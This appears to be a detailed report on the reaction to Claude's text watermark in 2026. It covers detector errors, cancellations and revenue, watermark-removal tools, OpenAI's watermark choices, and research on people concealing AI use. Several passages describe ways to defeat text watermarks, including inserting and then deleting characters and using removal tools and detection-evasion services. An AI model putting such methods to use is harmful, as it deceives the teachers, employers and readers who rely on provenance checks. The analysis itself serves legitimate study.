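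By early December 2026, no published disciplinary or employment case had relied on Claude's detector. This is weak evidence that nobody had used it that way, because the detector had been open for only three months and universities usually handle such cases in private. Bassett points to students outside Australia who successfully challenged their universities over AI detection, including one at Adelphi University in New York, but those disputes were about AI text classifiers, not watermark detectors.

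### AI text classifiers are the nearer risk

An employer who can't get Anthropic's detector can use a classifier such as Pangram instead, even on texts written before the watermark existed. Universities already use classifiers on a large scale, and many check student work with Turnitin's software. Bassett cites a July 2026 Turnitin report that found some AI use in more than 53% of submissions from Australian university students. At that rate, 1,000 essays would produce over 530 flags, compared with 188 in the watermark example. The report counts what the software flagged, so it doesn't show how many students broke a rule.

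*A watermark is not proof* describes an experience that many Claude users feared. It says that a person wrote all but one paragraph of the post, and that Claude wrote the remaining paragraph and cleaned up the grammar. Pangram classed the whole text as AI-written, with 0% human writing. No public Claude model had a watermark in August, so the watermark did not affect the result. If the account is accurate, an employer who trusted Pangram would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who wrote most of the post.

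This is a single case, and recent classifiers seem to make fewer such mistakes than older ones. Earp recalls an early study in which seven detectors often classified essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written, while getting almost all the native speakers' essays right. *A flag is not a verdict* describes a newer test in which three of four tools had no false positives. The tools missed AI text far more often than they wrongly flagged human text. After a program reworded AI text to make it sound human, one tool caught 22.5% of it and another only 2.5%. The researchers advised against using such tools as the only evidence in serious decisions.

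Zero false positives in one test doesn't mean the true rate is zero, and these results can't be compared directly with the 1% used for watermarks. Researchers set that 1% by choosing a threshold, whereas a classifier's rate depends on whose writing researchers test. One advantage of the watermark is that people writing without the key match it only by chance, whatever their style, so someone who writes stiff, textbook English without AI should be no more likely to get a false positive than a novelist.

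The advantage disappears if the same person asks Claude to make the English more fluent. A classifier may then pick up Claude's style and the watermark detector its word choices, and both results would be correct that Claude was involved. Using the two together would help a university rule out chance errors, because they fail for different reasons. In the essay example, the university could clear most of the 8 students who never used Claude, but many of the 90 whose own drafts Claude had rewritten or translated would probably get two flags instead of one.

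## What users did: cancellations, searches and removal tools

A post on X announcing a Claude cancellation takes a few seconds to write, and hardly anyone checks whether it is true. The number of actual cancellations would be much better evidence of how much the watermark mattered to customers, but only Anthropic has that number. The company commented on its numbers in a reply to Business Insider at the end of the first week.

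### Dozens of posts and no increase in cancellations

Business Insider published the reply on Friday 14 August, in the same article that reported dozens of cancellation posts. Later accounts paraphrase Anthropic in slightly different words. Subscription Insider wrote that the company had not seen "an overall increase in cancellations" since announcing the change. 凤凰网 wrote that the company had seen no upward trend, and Gizmodo that the number had not gone up. Total cancellations can stay level if more people leave because of the watermark while fewer leave for other reasons, and four days is a short time to see a trend.

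The posts and the statement can easily both be true. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude had a million paying subscribers and 5% of them cancelled in an ordinary month. About 6,700 people would then cancel in any four days, and chance alone would typically move that total up or down by about 80, so nobody would notice fifty extra cancellations.

The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how many people could have cancelled without posting about it. If one in twenty of those who left over the watermark posted about it, fifty posts would mean 1,000 cancellations. That would raise the four-day total by 15%, which Anthropic would probably have noticed. With ten million subscribers, the rise would be 1.5%, which the company could have taken for ordinary variation. Its statement therefore makes a mass departure in the first week unlikely, but is consistent with hundreds of cancellations, perhaps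 thousands.

Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, because it was preparing to sell shares. It had submitted a confidential draft of its stock market listing documents in June, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That gave it a reason to play down departures, but also a reason to avoid a false statement that investors could later hold against it. The reply covers only the days up to 14 August, so Michael Lopp, who was still looking for a replacement for Claude on 13 August, might not have been counted.

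In the cancellation post that Ubergizmo reproduced, the influencer John Ennis predicted that leaving Claude would hurt his engagement because "Claude complaint posts always do well". If he was right, such complaints reached more people than other posts about Claude, and people reading X that week would have overestimated how many customers were leaving.

People had also been saying for months that they were leaving Claude. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that some customers said they had already cancelled, and that Anthropic had acknowledged engineering mistakes behind a decline in its programming tool, Claude Code. In May, Anthropic put subscribers' use of outside agent tools, such as OpenClaw, on a separate credit meter. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described this as a chance for OpenAI to win heavy users for its own programming tool, Codex.

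Users had many grievances, including the Wall Street Journal article that some cancellers cited in August, so those who mentioned the watermark in a post may have been naming only the latest one. Gizmodo thought the cancellations might be "a blip", or even less.

### Revenue after the announcement

Anthropic's securities filings are a second place to look for damage. The company filed for its listing on 26 October and added its third-quarter results a week later. Revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had grown by 144% in the April to June quarter.

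The third-quarter slowdown may have had causes other than a boycott, although more than half of the quarter came after the watermark announcement. Revenue had more than doubled in the previous quarter, which rarely happens twice in a row. Anthropic also estimated that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts had taken about $600 million off its growth between the two quarters. Revenue was still more than ten times as high as a year earlier, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

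A boycott by individual subscribers would have been far too small to show up in Anthropic's quarterly revenue. If 100,000 people on the $100 Max plan had cancelled on the day the help page appeared, Anthropic would have lost about $17 million by the end of September, or 0.1% of the quarter's revenue. The price reductions and discounts cost it about 35 times as much.

Businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, according to the investment data company PitchBook (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by the end of September more than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in twelve months. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago, counting those who left as paying nothing. At 900%,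 the increased spending of customers who stayed would have hidden the loss of a great many small accounts.

The results therefore make it unlikely that large companies left in large numbers, but they can't show whether the protesters, who were freelancers and writers, did.

On 20 August, 鉅亨網's *退訂潮？* ("A wave of cancellations?", 2026) reported that growth in Claude Code's revenue had fallen to 5.2%, from more than 600% earlier in the year. The watermark can't have caused this slowdown, because the Taiwanese financial site took the figures from an outside tracker whose data ended on 10 August, the day Anthropic's help page appeared. The article mentioned the watermark as one cause of discontent among developers, along with changes to usage limits, and described Codex as catching up quickly.

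### Searches for "AI watermark remover"

Users could also keep their subscriptions and look for a way to remove the watermark. Google searches for "AI watermark remover" in the United States rose by 60% in a week, according to a Business Insider figure that Stanciuc (2026) repeated on 19 August in *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*.

The figure comes from Google Trends, which shows how popular a search is relative to its own peak. It gives no absolute numbers, so a rise from 500 searches to 800 looks the same as a rise from 50,000 to 80,000.

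The phrase also doesn't mention Claude or text. Dozens of tools were already advertised as removing AI marks from images and videos, and people looking for those would have typed the same words. If their searches continued at the previous week's level, about three in eight searches after the rise were new. Some of the new searches would have come from journalists, teachers who wanted to know what their students might find, and people who had just read about removers in the news.

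Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude’s AI Text Watermark* attributed the interest to people who don't want others to find out that they use AI for work. That may describe many of them, but the index doesn't separate searches by motive. It would combine searches by a student who wants to hand in Claude's essay with those by a writer who fears that a copy edit will make her look like a cheat.

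### Guillaume Meyer and the other tool makers

The best-known removal tool was Watermarks Remover, made by Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur who founded Memo, an AI tool for online shops. Within days of Anthropic's announcement, he released it as open source on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He said the first version took him about five hours.

GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), a summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, mentioned a removal project with more than 4,500 stars on 13 August, apparently Meyer's. His project had more than 14,000 stars by 19 August, and Gizmodo soon reported over 15,000, along with thousands of forks, which are copies of the code that other people can change.

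If the first figure was Meyer's, his project, which took five hours to make, gained about 9,500 stars in six days. But people can star a tool without ever running it, and some may have done so to annoy Anthropic. Forking takes slightly more commitment, though many forks are never modified. Neither number includes people without a GitHub account, so both are better measures of interest among programmers than among students or novelists.

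Meyer told Business Insider that he was "all for content attribution" but opposed this technique. He objected that watermarking "treats authorship as a binary thing", because a text can carry the mark whether Claude wrote all of it or only edited it lightly. Anthropic answered in its blog post that the watermark isn't meant to establish authorship. Both can be right, because readers may take the mark as a claim about authorship even if it isn't meant as one.

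CREATe, a university centre for copyright research, said a watermark remover was inevitable but found Meyer's explanation less predictable. Meyer said he simply disliked the way Claude marks text and wasn't trying to help anyone commit fraud or hide copyright infringement. There is no particular reason to doubt him, as Peter Harrell and Maya Sen had made a similar complaint about edited text.

The people who use his tool may not share his motive. A remover that worked would be just as useful to someone whose essay Claude had written from start to finish. It would also leave the reader with less information. Someone who wanted better attribution might instead have built a tool to record which parts of a text came from Claude, which would have been useless to people who wanted to hide their use of it.

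Sabrina Ramonov, who teaches entrepreneurs to use AI, announced a free remover that runs in the browser, according to IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026). Another developer, Aneja, built one after Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, raised watermark removal as a business idea in a post. Graham evidently thought people might pay for this, but Meyer's and Ramonov's tools were free, so we can't tell from their popularity whether he was right.

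Among the tools available in August, SC Media listed existing services that help people evade AI detection. People were already paying for such services before Anthropic's announcement. The services are better evidence of a lasting wish to hide AI text than a few days of stars, because someone has to pay to keep them running.

### No demonstration against Claude's detector

Nobody has publicly shown that any of these tools defeats Claude's detector. Nobody could have shown it in August, because there was no detector and no watermarked text. Any Claude essay run through a remover that month had no watermark to begin with, so if a detector later found none, that would not show that the remover had worked.

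On 17 August, *Claude ya marca todo el texto generado con una marca de agua* (Martín, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether anyone could remove the mark.

The tools' makers differed in how much they promised. On 13 August, SC Media reported that claims of successful removal were widespread but unverified, and that many tools handled only simpler marks. Meyer acknowledged then that his tool could not yet remove a watermark in the wording. Six days later he had a version meant to do so, but he did not guarantee that it would work.

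Testing removal tools became possible in principle in September, when independent researchers could apply for access to the detector. A researcher with access could take many watermarked texts, process half of them with a remover and compare the detector's results for the two halves. The tools' makers may not qualify for access, and most of their users don't. Users therefore have no way to tell whether a remover works, and one that doesn't can keep its good reputation until someone who used it gets into trouble.

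On 4 September, Jonniaux (2026), in *Watermark sur Claude*, warned French readers against websites that promised to erase the mark, calling them a scam. SC Media also warned that installing software built in a few days can create security problems.

A Chinese investigation of image tools used a better test. Reporters at Southern Metropolis Daily bought two cheap programs that promised to hide the AI origin of pictures, subscribed to an app that offered the same service, and posted images before and after processing. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (尹, 2026) reports that the social media platforms labelled the originals as AI-generated within ten minutes but did not label the processed versions. The reporters could see whether the tools had worked because the platforms display their labels to everyone. The result doesn't apply to Claude's text, which has a different kind of mark and a different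 detector.

Most of the Chinese tools cost between 1 and 10 yuan (roughly 15 cents to $1.40), and the app cost 19.8 yuan a month. Dozens of sellers thought the tools were worth selling, but it is unclear from the prices how many people bought them.

It is unclear whether interest in removing Claude's watermark lasted into the autumn. Jonniaux's warning seems to be the latest press report on the subject, and it came only three days after the first watermarked models. The current number of stars on Meyer's project would not settle the question, because people rarely take a star back and the total keeps growing long after most of them have lost interest. New stars per week would be more informative, as would the search index for late September, when removal tools first had watermarked text to work on.

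Makers of removal tools face different laws in different places. Gizmodo pointed out that no rule stops a person from removing the watermark, since the EU AI Act puts the marking duty on providers. But in a comment relayed by IT之家, one of Business Insider's interviewees noted that a removal tool that generates new text with AI may have to mark that text under EU law.

China's labelling rules go further, forbidding anyone to remove AI labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so. A lawyer told the Southern Metropolis Daily that the sellers were directly violating them.

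### Where leavers could go

ChatGPT was an obvious alternative in August for someone who wanted text without a watermark. OpenAI, which had once decided against watermarking text, was then focused on watermarking images and audio, according to Axios. TechRadar suggested in a headline that EU rules could push OpenAI and Google to follow Anthropic, but Google already watermarked Gemini's text. OpenAI began watermarking text in October.

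The table lists what the main alternatives had done or promised.

| Provider | Known position on marking text |
|---|---|
| Google | Has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024; signed the Code of Practice |
| OpenAI | Has watermarked text since 5 October 2026, automatically only for ChatGPT users in the EU; signed the Code |
| Meta | Signed the Code; its researchers have published and tested a text watermark, TextSeal |
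| Microsoft | Signed the Code; used file labels for some AI-generated media in August |
| xAI | Had not signed the Code in August, but Article 50(2) applies to it in the EU |
| Chinese providers | Must put hidden labels in generated files under Chinese rules; Article 50(2) also applies if they serve the EU |

Google's and OpenAI's positions are fairly clear, but it is unclear how far Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese companies had got with marking text by the December deadline. A company's signature is only a promise to mark text, and a method it publishes may never be used in a product.

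Arturo Villarroya may still get a watermark after moving to Grok. Staying out of the Code gave xAI more freedom over how to mark text, but the company still had to mark text in the EU. If xAI limits any watermark to Europe, as OpenAI does by default, whether Villarroya gets one will depend on where he lives.

It is less clear whether the Chinese providers that interest Vladislav Rajtmajer would help him avoid watermarks. 尹 describes the Chinese rules in connection with images, where the hidden label is in the file's metadata, so the rules may not affect text that Rajtmajer copies out of a chat. But he lives in the Czech Republic, so a Chinese company that serves him there also falls under the AI Act. If he ran an open model on his own computer, he could decide whether to use a watermark. The choice may matter little for the code he delivers to clients, because under the Commission's guidelines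 the marking duty does not cover source code.

No published figures link a rise in any rival's users to Claude's watermark. Codex was gaining ground, but OpenAI had been courting Claude's heavy users since at least May. Business Insider interviewed four people, and 凤凰网 reports the next choice of only two of them, Villarroya and Rajtmajer. Neither named ChatGPT, although its text carried no watermark at the time. Two people are too few to show what most people who left Claude wanted, or how much they considered which companies watermarked their text.

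OpenAI's decision to treat Europe separately allows a better test. Since October, ChatGPT has watermarked text by default for new users in Paris but not in Chicago, while Claude's newer models watermark text in both cities. If many people choose a chatbot to avoid detection, Claude should have lost more market share to ChatGPT in the United States than in the EU after 5 October. Differences in price, advertising and new models would complicate the comparison, but Anthropic and OpenAI could make a first attempt with the subscription records they already have.

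## Surveys and experiments on hiding AI use

The people who left Claude in August selected themselves, and some had grievances besides the watermark. To learn how many people want undetectable AI writing, a researcher has to ask people who didn't volunteer for a protest. OpenAI surveyed such people in April 2023, while it was working on its own text watermark.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had a working text watermark but had not released it. The newspaper drew on internal documents about two surveys, and the software developer Willison (2024) quoted the main results on his blog. In one survey, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT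 less if it watermarked its text and a competitor did not.

The same person can hold both views. A detection tool sounds useful when they think about other people's essays and job applications, and less welcome when they think about their own.

The users' answers don't show how many of the 30% had something to hide. All of them might have belonged to the 69% who expected false accusations, in which case many may have feared an unreliable detector. But the two shares add up to slightly less than 100%, so it is also possible that none of them did. They must then have disliked the watermark for another reason, which may or may not have been that they wanted to pass off AI text as their own.

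"Use less" is also a vague answer, since it covers both a student who would write one essay a term elsewhere and a customer who would leave for good. The Journal described the respondents as loyal users, who may depend on ChatGPT more than most people and be slower to give it up. Because the figures come from internal documents, outsiders can't check how OpenAI chose the sample or worded the questions.

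According to the Journal, OpenAI's employees wavered between the company's commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users. The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* also described the company as worried about losing users. OpenAI responded by adding an update, dated 4 August, to its May blog post *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). In it, the company did not mention losing customers. It gave technical and social reasons for caution, and said it had put images and audio first because they carried higher risks.

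One reason was that people could get around the watermark. OpenAI said its method was highly accurate and held up against local changes such as paraphrasing. It held up less well if someone translated the text or had another model reword it. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete the characters. This should work against any method that, like Scott Aaronson's, uses the preceding tokens to choose each new one. Deleting the characters changes which tokens precede each word, so the detector computes the wrong values.

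OpenAI also said its research suggested that a watermark could affect some groups disproportionately, and might stigmatise AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers, but it gave no figures. The harm would come from how readers judged people correctly identified as having used ChatGPT, whereas some classifiers mistake non-native speakers' own prose for a machine's.

The last concern was that even a low false positive rate would produce many errors if people checked enough text. If a detector wrongly flagged one text in 10,000, schools that checked 10 million essays would get 1,000 false flags.

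Willison argued that a watermark might make sense if ChatGPT were the only chatbot, but a determined cheat could pick a competitor that didn't use one. OpenAI would then lose the customer without stopping the cheating.

### What users said they would do and what happened at Anthropic

In September 2026, Claude came close to meeting the condition in OpenAI's question, since its new models had a watermark and ChatGPT did not. However, Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) pointed out that Google already seemed to be doing something similar with Gemini, so users who switched to it might not avoid a watermark.

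Anthropic said after four days that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations, which it could not have said if 30% of Claude's subscribers had cancelled. But the two results measure different things, because a subscriber who keeps Claude for programming and writes cover letters with ChatGPT is using Claude less without cancelling. Anthropic's statement also came very early, before any public Claude model had the watermark.

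In its question, OpenAI also told people about the watermark and the rival without one. Real customers have to hear about both, then care enough about the difference to change a habit, so surveys of this kind tend to overstate how many people will act. The customers also differed. OpenAI asked ChatGPT users in 2023, while many of Claude's heaviest users in 2026 were programmers, whose code carries little watermark.

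Anthropic could make a fairer comparison by measuring how much the same users relied on Claude before and after they heard about the watermark. If they used it less for essays and letters but not for code, that would suggest that some had done what OpenAI's respondents said they would do.

When OpenAI introduced a text watermark in October 2026, it turned it on by default only in the EU. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that business customers anywhere could switch it on for some models, but that it stayed off unless they did. OpenAI said the regional approach gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". The company added in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that views about the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarks were still developing.

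That decision fits the worry about losing users, though OpenAI did not cite it. A customer in Chicago who dislikes watermarks has no reason to leave ChatGPT over one that is off by default.

### How many workers and students hide AI use

Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG to survey employees about how they had used AI at work. The sample included more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 57% of employees admitted to non-transparent use, meaning they had passed off AI-generated content as their own *or* kept quiet about using AI.

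Press coverage simplified the 57% figure. The university's own press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, said that 57% of employees hide their use of AI and present AI-generated work as their own. The detailed results rule this out. 55% of employees answered one of the two questions by saying they had done it at least rarely, and 61% said so for the other. At most 55% can therefore have done both, and at least 61% must have done one or the other. The 57% lies between these limits, so it is probably some kind of average.

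In the detailed results on how often people did these things, 39% answered "sometimes" or more often on one question and 42% on the other. The rest of those who admitted it said "rarely", which could mean only once.

The percentages probably leave out the 27% of employees who never use AI at work. If so, the 57% corresponds to roughly 42% of all employees. But the survey also likely understates such behaviour. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people may have under-reported behaviour that makes them look bad, even though the survey was anonymous.

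Students admitted to more in a study of roughly 2,400 of them, about two thirds at university and the others at school or in vocational training. 75% had avoided revealing their use of AI (56% at least sometimes), and 64% had presented AI-generated content as their own. Because 75% and 64% add up to 139%, at least 39% must have done both.

The answers differ greatly between countries. The table draws on KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI China snapshot* (2025), its *New Zealand snapshot* (2025) and its *US summary report* (2025). The Australian figures come from HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work*.

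| Country | Non-transparent use of AI at work | Use that broke the employer's policies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 56% |
| Australia | 51% | 44% |
| United States | 50% | 44% |
| New Zealand | 43% | 34% |

KPMG's country summaries label the first column "presented AI-generated content as their own", but this seems to be shorthand for the combined measure.

The twofold gap between China and New Zealand in hiding AI use may partly reflect how often workers use AI. At least 80% of employees in China use it at work regularly, compared with less than half in most advanced economies, and someone who uses AI every day has many more chances not to mention it. Chinese employees may also feel less need to mention a tool that most of their colleagues use.

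All these answers date from before Claude had a watermark, and the workplace data is from 2024. The answers show how many people kept quiet about using AI when exposure was unlikely, but not how many would have paid for a tool or changed chatbots to keep exposure unlikely.

### Broken rules, stigma and nothing to disclose

An employee can keep quiet about using AI for at least three reasons. She may be breaking a rule. She may be allowed to use AI but expect her boss to think less of her for it. Or it may never occur to her that anyone would want to know, just as she wouldn't mention using a spellchecker. In all three cases she could truthfully say in a survey that she had presented AI-generated content as her own, but only in the first two does she have a reason to fear a detector.

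The question about whether people "avoided revealing" AI use separates them better, because avoiding something suggests a decision, whereas someone can present AI text as their own just by signing a meeting reminder that ChatGPT drafted.

Gillespie and colleagues asked separately about rule-breaking, and 44% of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines. Since 61% admitted to one of the two kinds of non-transparent use, at least 17% had been non-transparent without, by their own account, ever breaking those rules. These people were either avoiding stigma or saw nothing to disclose.

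The share who had done both is much harder to pin down.

| Group | Non-transparent, on the more common measure | Broke a policy with AI | Did both | Non-transparent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 61% | 44% | 5% to 44% | 17% to 56% |
| Students | 75% | 59% | 34% to 59% | 16% to 41% |

The ranges follow from the totals alone, assuming that the same people answered both questions. At least a third of the students had both avoided revealing AI use and broken their institution's rules. For employees, the minimum is only 5%. Rule-breaking could therefore explain most concealment at work or very little of it, whereas a substantial share of the students who concealed AI use must also have broken rules. Even those students may have done the two things at different times. For example, a student could break a rule by uploading copyrighted course material in October, then conceal a permitted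 use of AI to write a summary in March.

More than half of employees (56%) had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and so had 73% of students. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether it did. A worker who doesn't know the rules may keep quiet to be safe, and would find it hard to say whether she was hiding a breach.

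Use of generative AI that contravened policies, such as uploading company data to a public chatbot, was most common among employees whose organisation banned the technology (67%), followed by those with a guiding policy (56%) and those with no policy (33%). The report suggests that bans may not work. But a ban turns ordinary uses into violations, so some of those employees may have behaved no differently from employees at other organisations.

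A survey could separate the three reasons by asking writers about one recent text. It could ask whether a rule forbade AI for that text, whether they would have minded the reader knowing, and whether they thought about mentioning the AI use. Asking whether they would have used a different tool if the text had carried a watermark would connect the answers to what happened at Anthropic.

### What disclosure costs an honest user

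The second reason, fear of stigma, makes sense only if readers think less of people who use AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, published in 2025 as *The transparency dilemma*. Only some participants learned that a person had used AI for a task, and the researchers compared how much the two groups trusted that person.

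Trust fell in every case the researchers tested. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports three of the results: students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. The researchers also tested the case of a job applicant who admitted to writing a cover letter with AI, a situation close to what many Claude users feared.

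Trust declined even when Schilke and Reimann had people say that they used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the result. Michael Lopp and Peter Harrell worried in August that readers would mistake a proofread text for one Claude had written. The experiments suggest that some readers would trust them less even if they knew Claude had only proofread the text.

The loss of trust was smaller among people with a favourable view of technology, but participants who often used AI themselves also lost trust in people who admitted using it. These percentages measure how participants rated their trust, so they don't show that a fifth of a designer's clients would leave.

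In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up paper, Schilke and Reimann looked for the cause. They asked 130 people to imagine an acquaintance, a human resources manager, who said she had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of the 76 who found this inappropriate, some said it wasn't common practice, and others said she was "taking the easy route" or that it seemed insincere. The other 54 had no objection and took no further part, so the interviews show why people disapprove but not how common disapproval is.

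The researchers then ran an experiment in which participants judged someone who either did or did not disclose AI use. Disclosure made the person's way of working seem less typical. This made the person seem less committed and less authentic, and participants trusted them less. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment.

If that explanation is right, the penalty should shrink as AI becomes common at work, because using it will no longer look unusual. Both researchers have said the penalty may fade. For now, they warn, it can encourage people to hide their AI use and disadvantage those who follow disclosure rules, even when their work is just as good.

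The follow-up repeats the original finding but comes from the same two people. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, a separate team, provide better support with a preregistered experiment. They showed 547 participants a message and varied who had supposedly written it. Participants judged messages written entirely by AI less favourably, and the same "AI penalty" applied to messages that a person had written with AI's help. The experiment had six versions with only about 90 participants each, so it was better suited to measuring a clear penalty than small differences between kinds of help.

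*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of news readers, had more mixed results. Its 40 participants read articles on politics and lifestyle with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Not every disclosure lowered trust, and the researchers described a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in the news. A study this small could easily have missed a modest loss of trust. Readers may also judge a newspaper differently from a colleague because they expect a newspaper to have an editor and a policy.

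So the penalty seems real in many settings, though its size probably depends on who is disclosing what to whom. People who have permission to use AI and use it well can still have a reason to hide it, yet the advice they get is to disclose it. EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, an article from a Mexican business school about Schilke and Reimann's research, describes disclosure as one of the points experts agree on most, with some even recommending that people include their prompts.

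### When someone else reveals it

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, they describe a choice between accepting a possible backlash for disclosing AI use and risking a worse one if it is discovered later.

A simple calculation shows how a detector changes that choice. Suppose that disclosure costs a designer 20% of a client's trust, as in the experiment. If exposure costs a larger share, e, and happens with probability p, staying silent costs p × e on average. Silence is therefore the cheaper option as long as

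p < 20% / e.

If exposure reduces the client's trust by 40%, the designer loses less trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of exposure is above one in two. Even if exposure destroyed the client's trust completely, that threshold would be one in five. Someone who cares only about being trusted will therefore often keep quiet, without breaking any rule.

Claude's watermark raises the chance of exposure only if the reader can get the text tested and the detector can find the mark. Most employers and clients can't currently use Anthropic's detector. Even if they could, a 1,000-token letter that Claude had only proofread would have about a 2% chance of being flagged, according to the one-layer model used earlier. That is far below one in five, so the writer would lose less trust by saying nothing, even if every reader checked.

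In the same model, a new 1,000-token essay by Claude has a 95% chance of being flagged if tested. If exposure reduces a reader's trust by 40% and disclosure reduces it by 20%, admitting to AI use becomes the better choice once the reader tests more than about 53% of essays. A university could test that many, but a freelancer's client probably won't, even if Anthropic opens the detector to everyone.

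The calculation covers only trust. A student who has broken a rule also risks failing the course, and some people disclose because they think it is right. Schilke and Reimann note that the threat of detection can motivate people to follow a mandatory disclosure policy. Claude's watermark would pose that threat mainly to people who hand in long texts that Claude wrote, and hardly at all to those who ask it to correct a letter.
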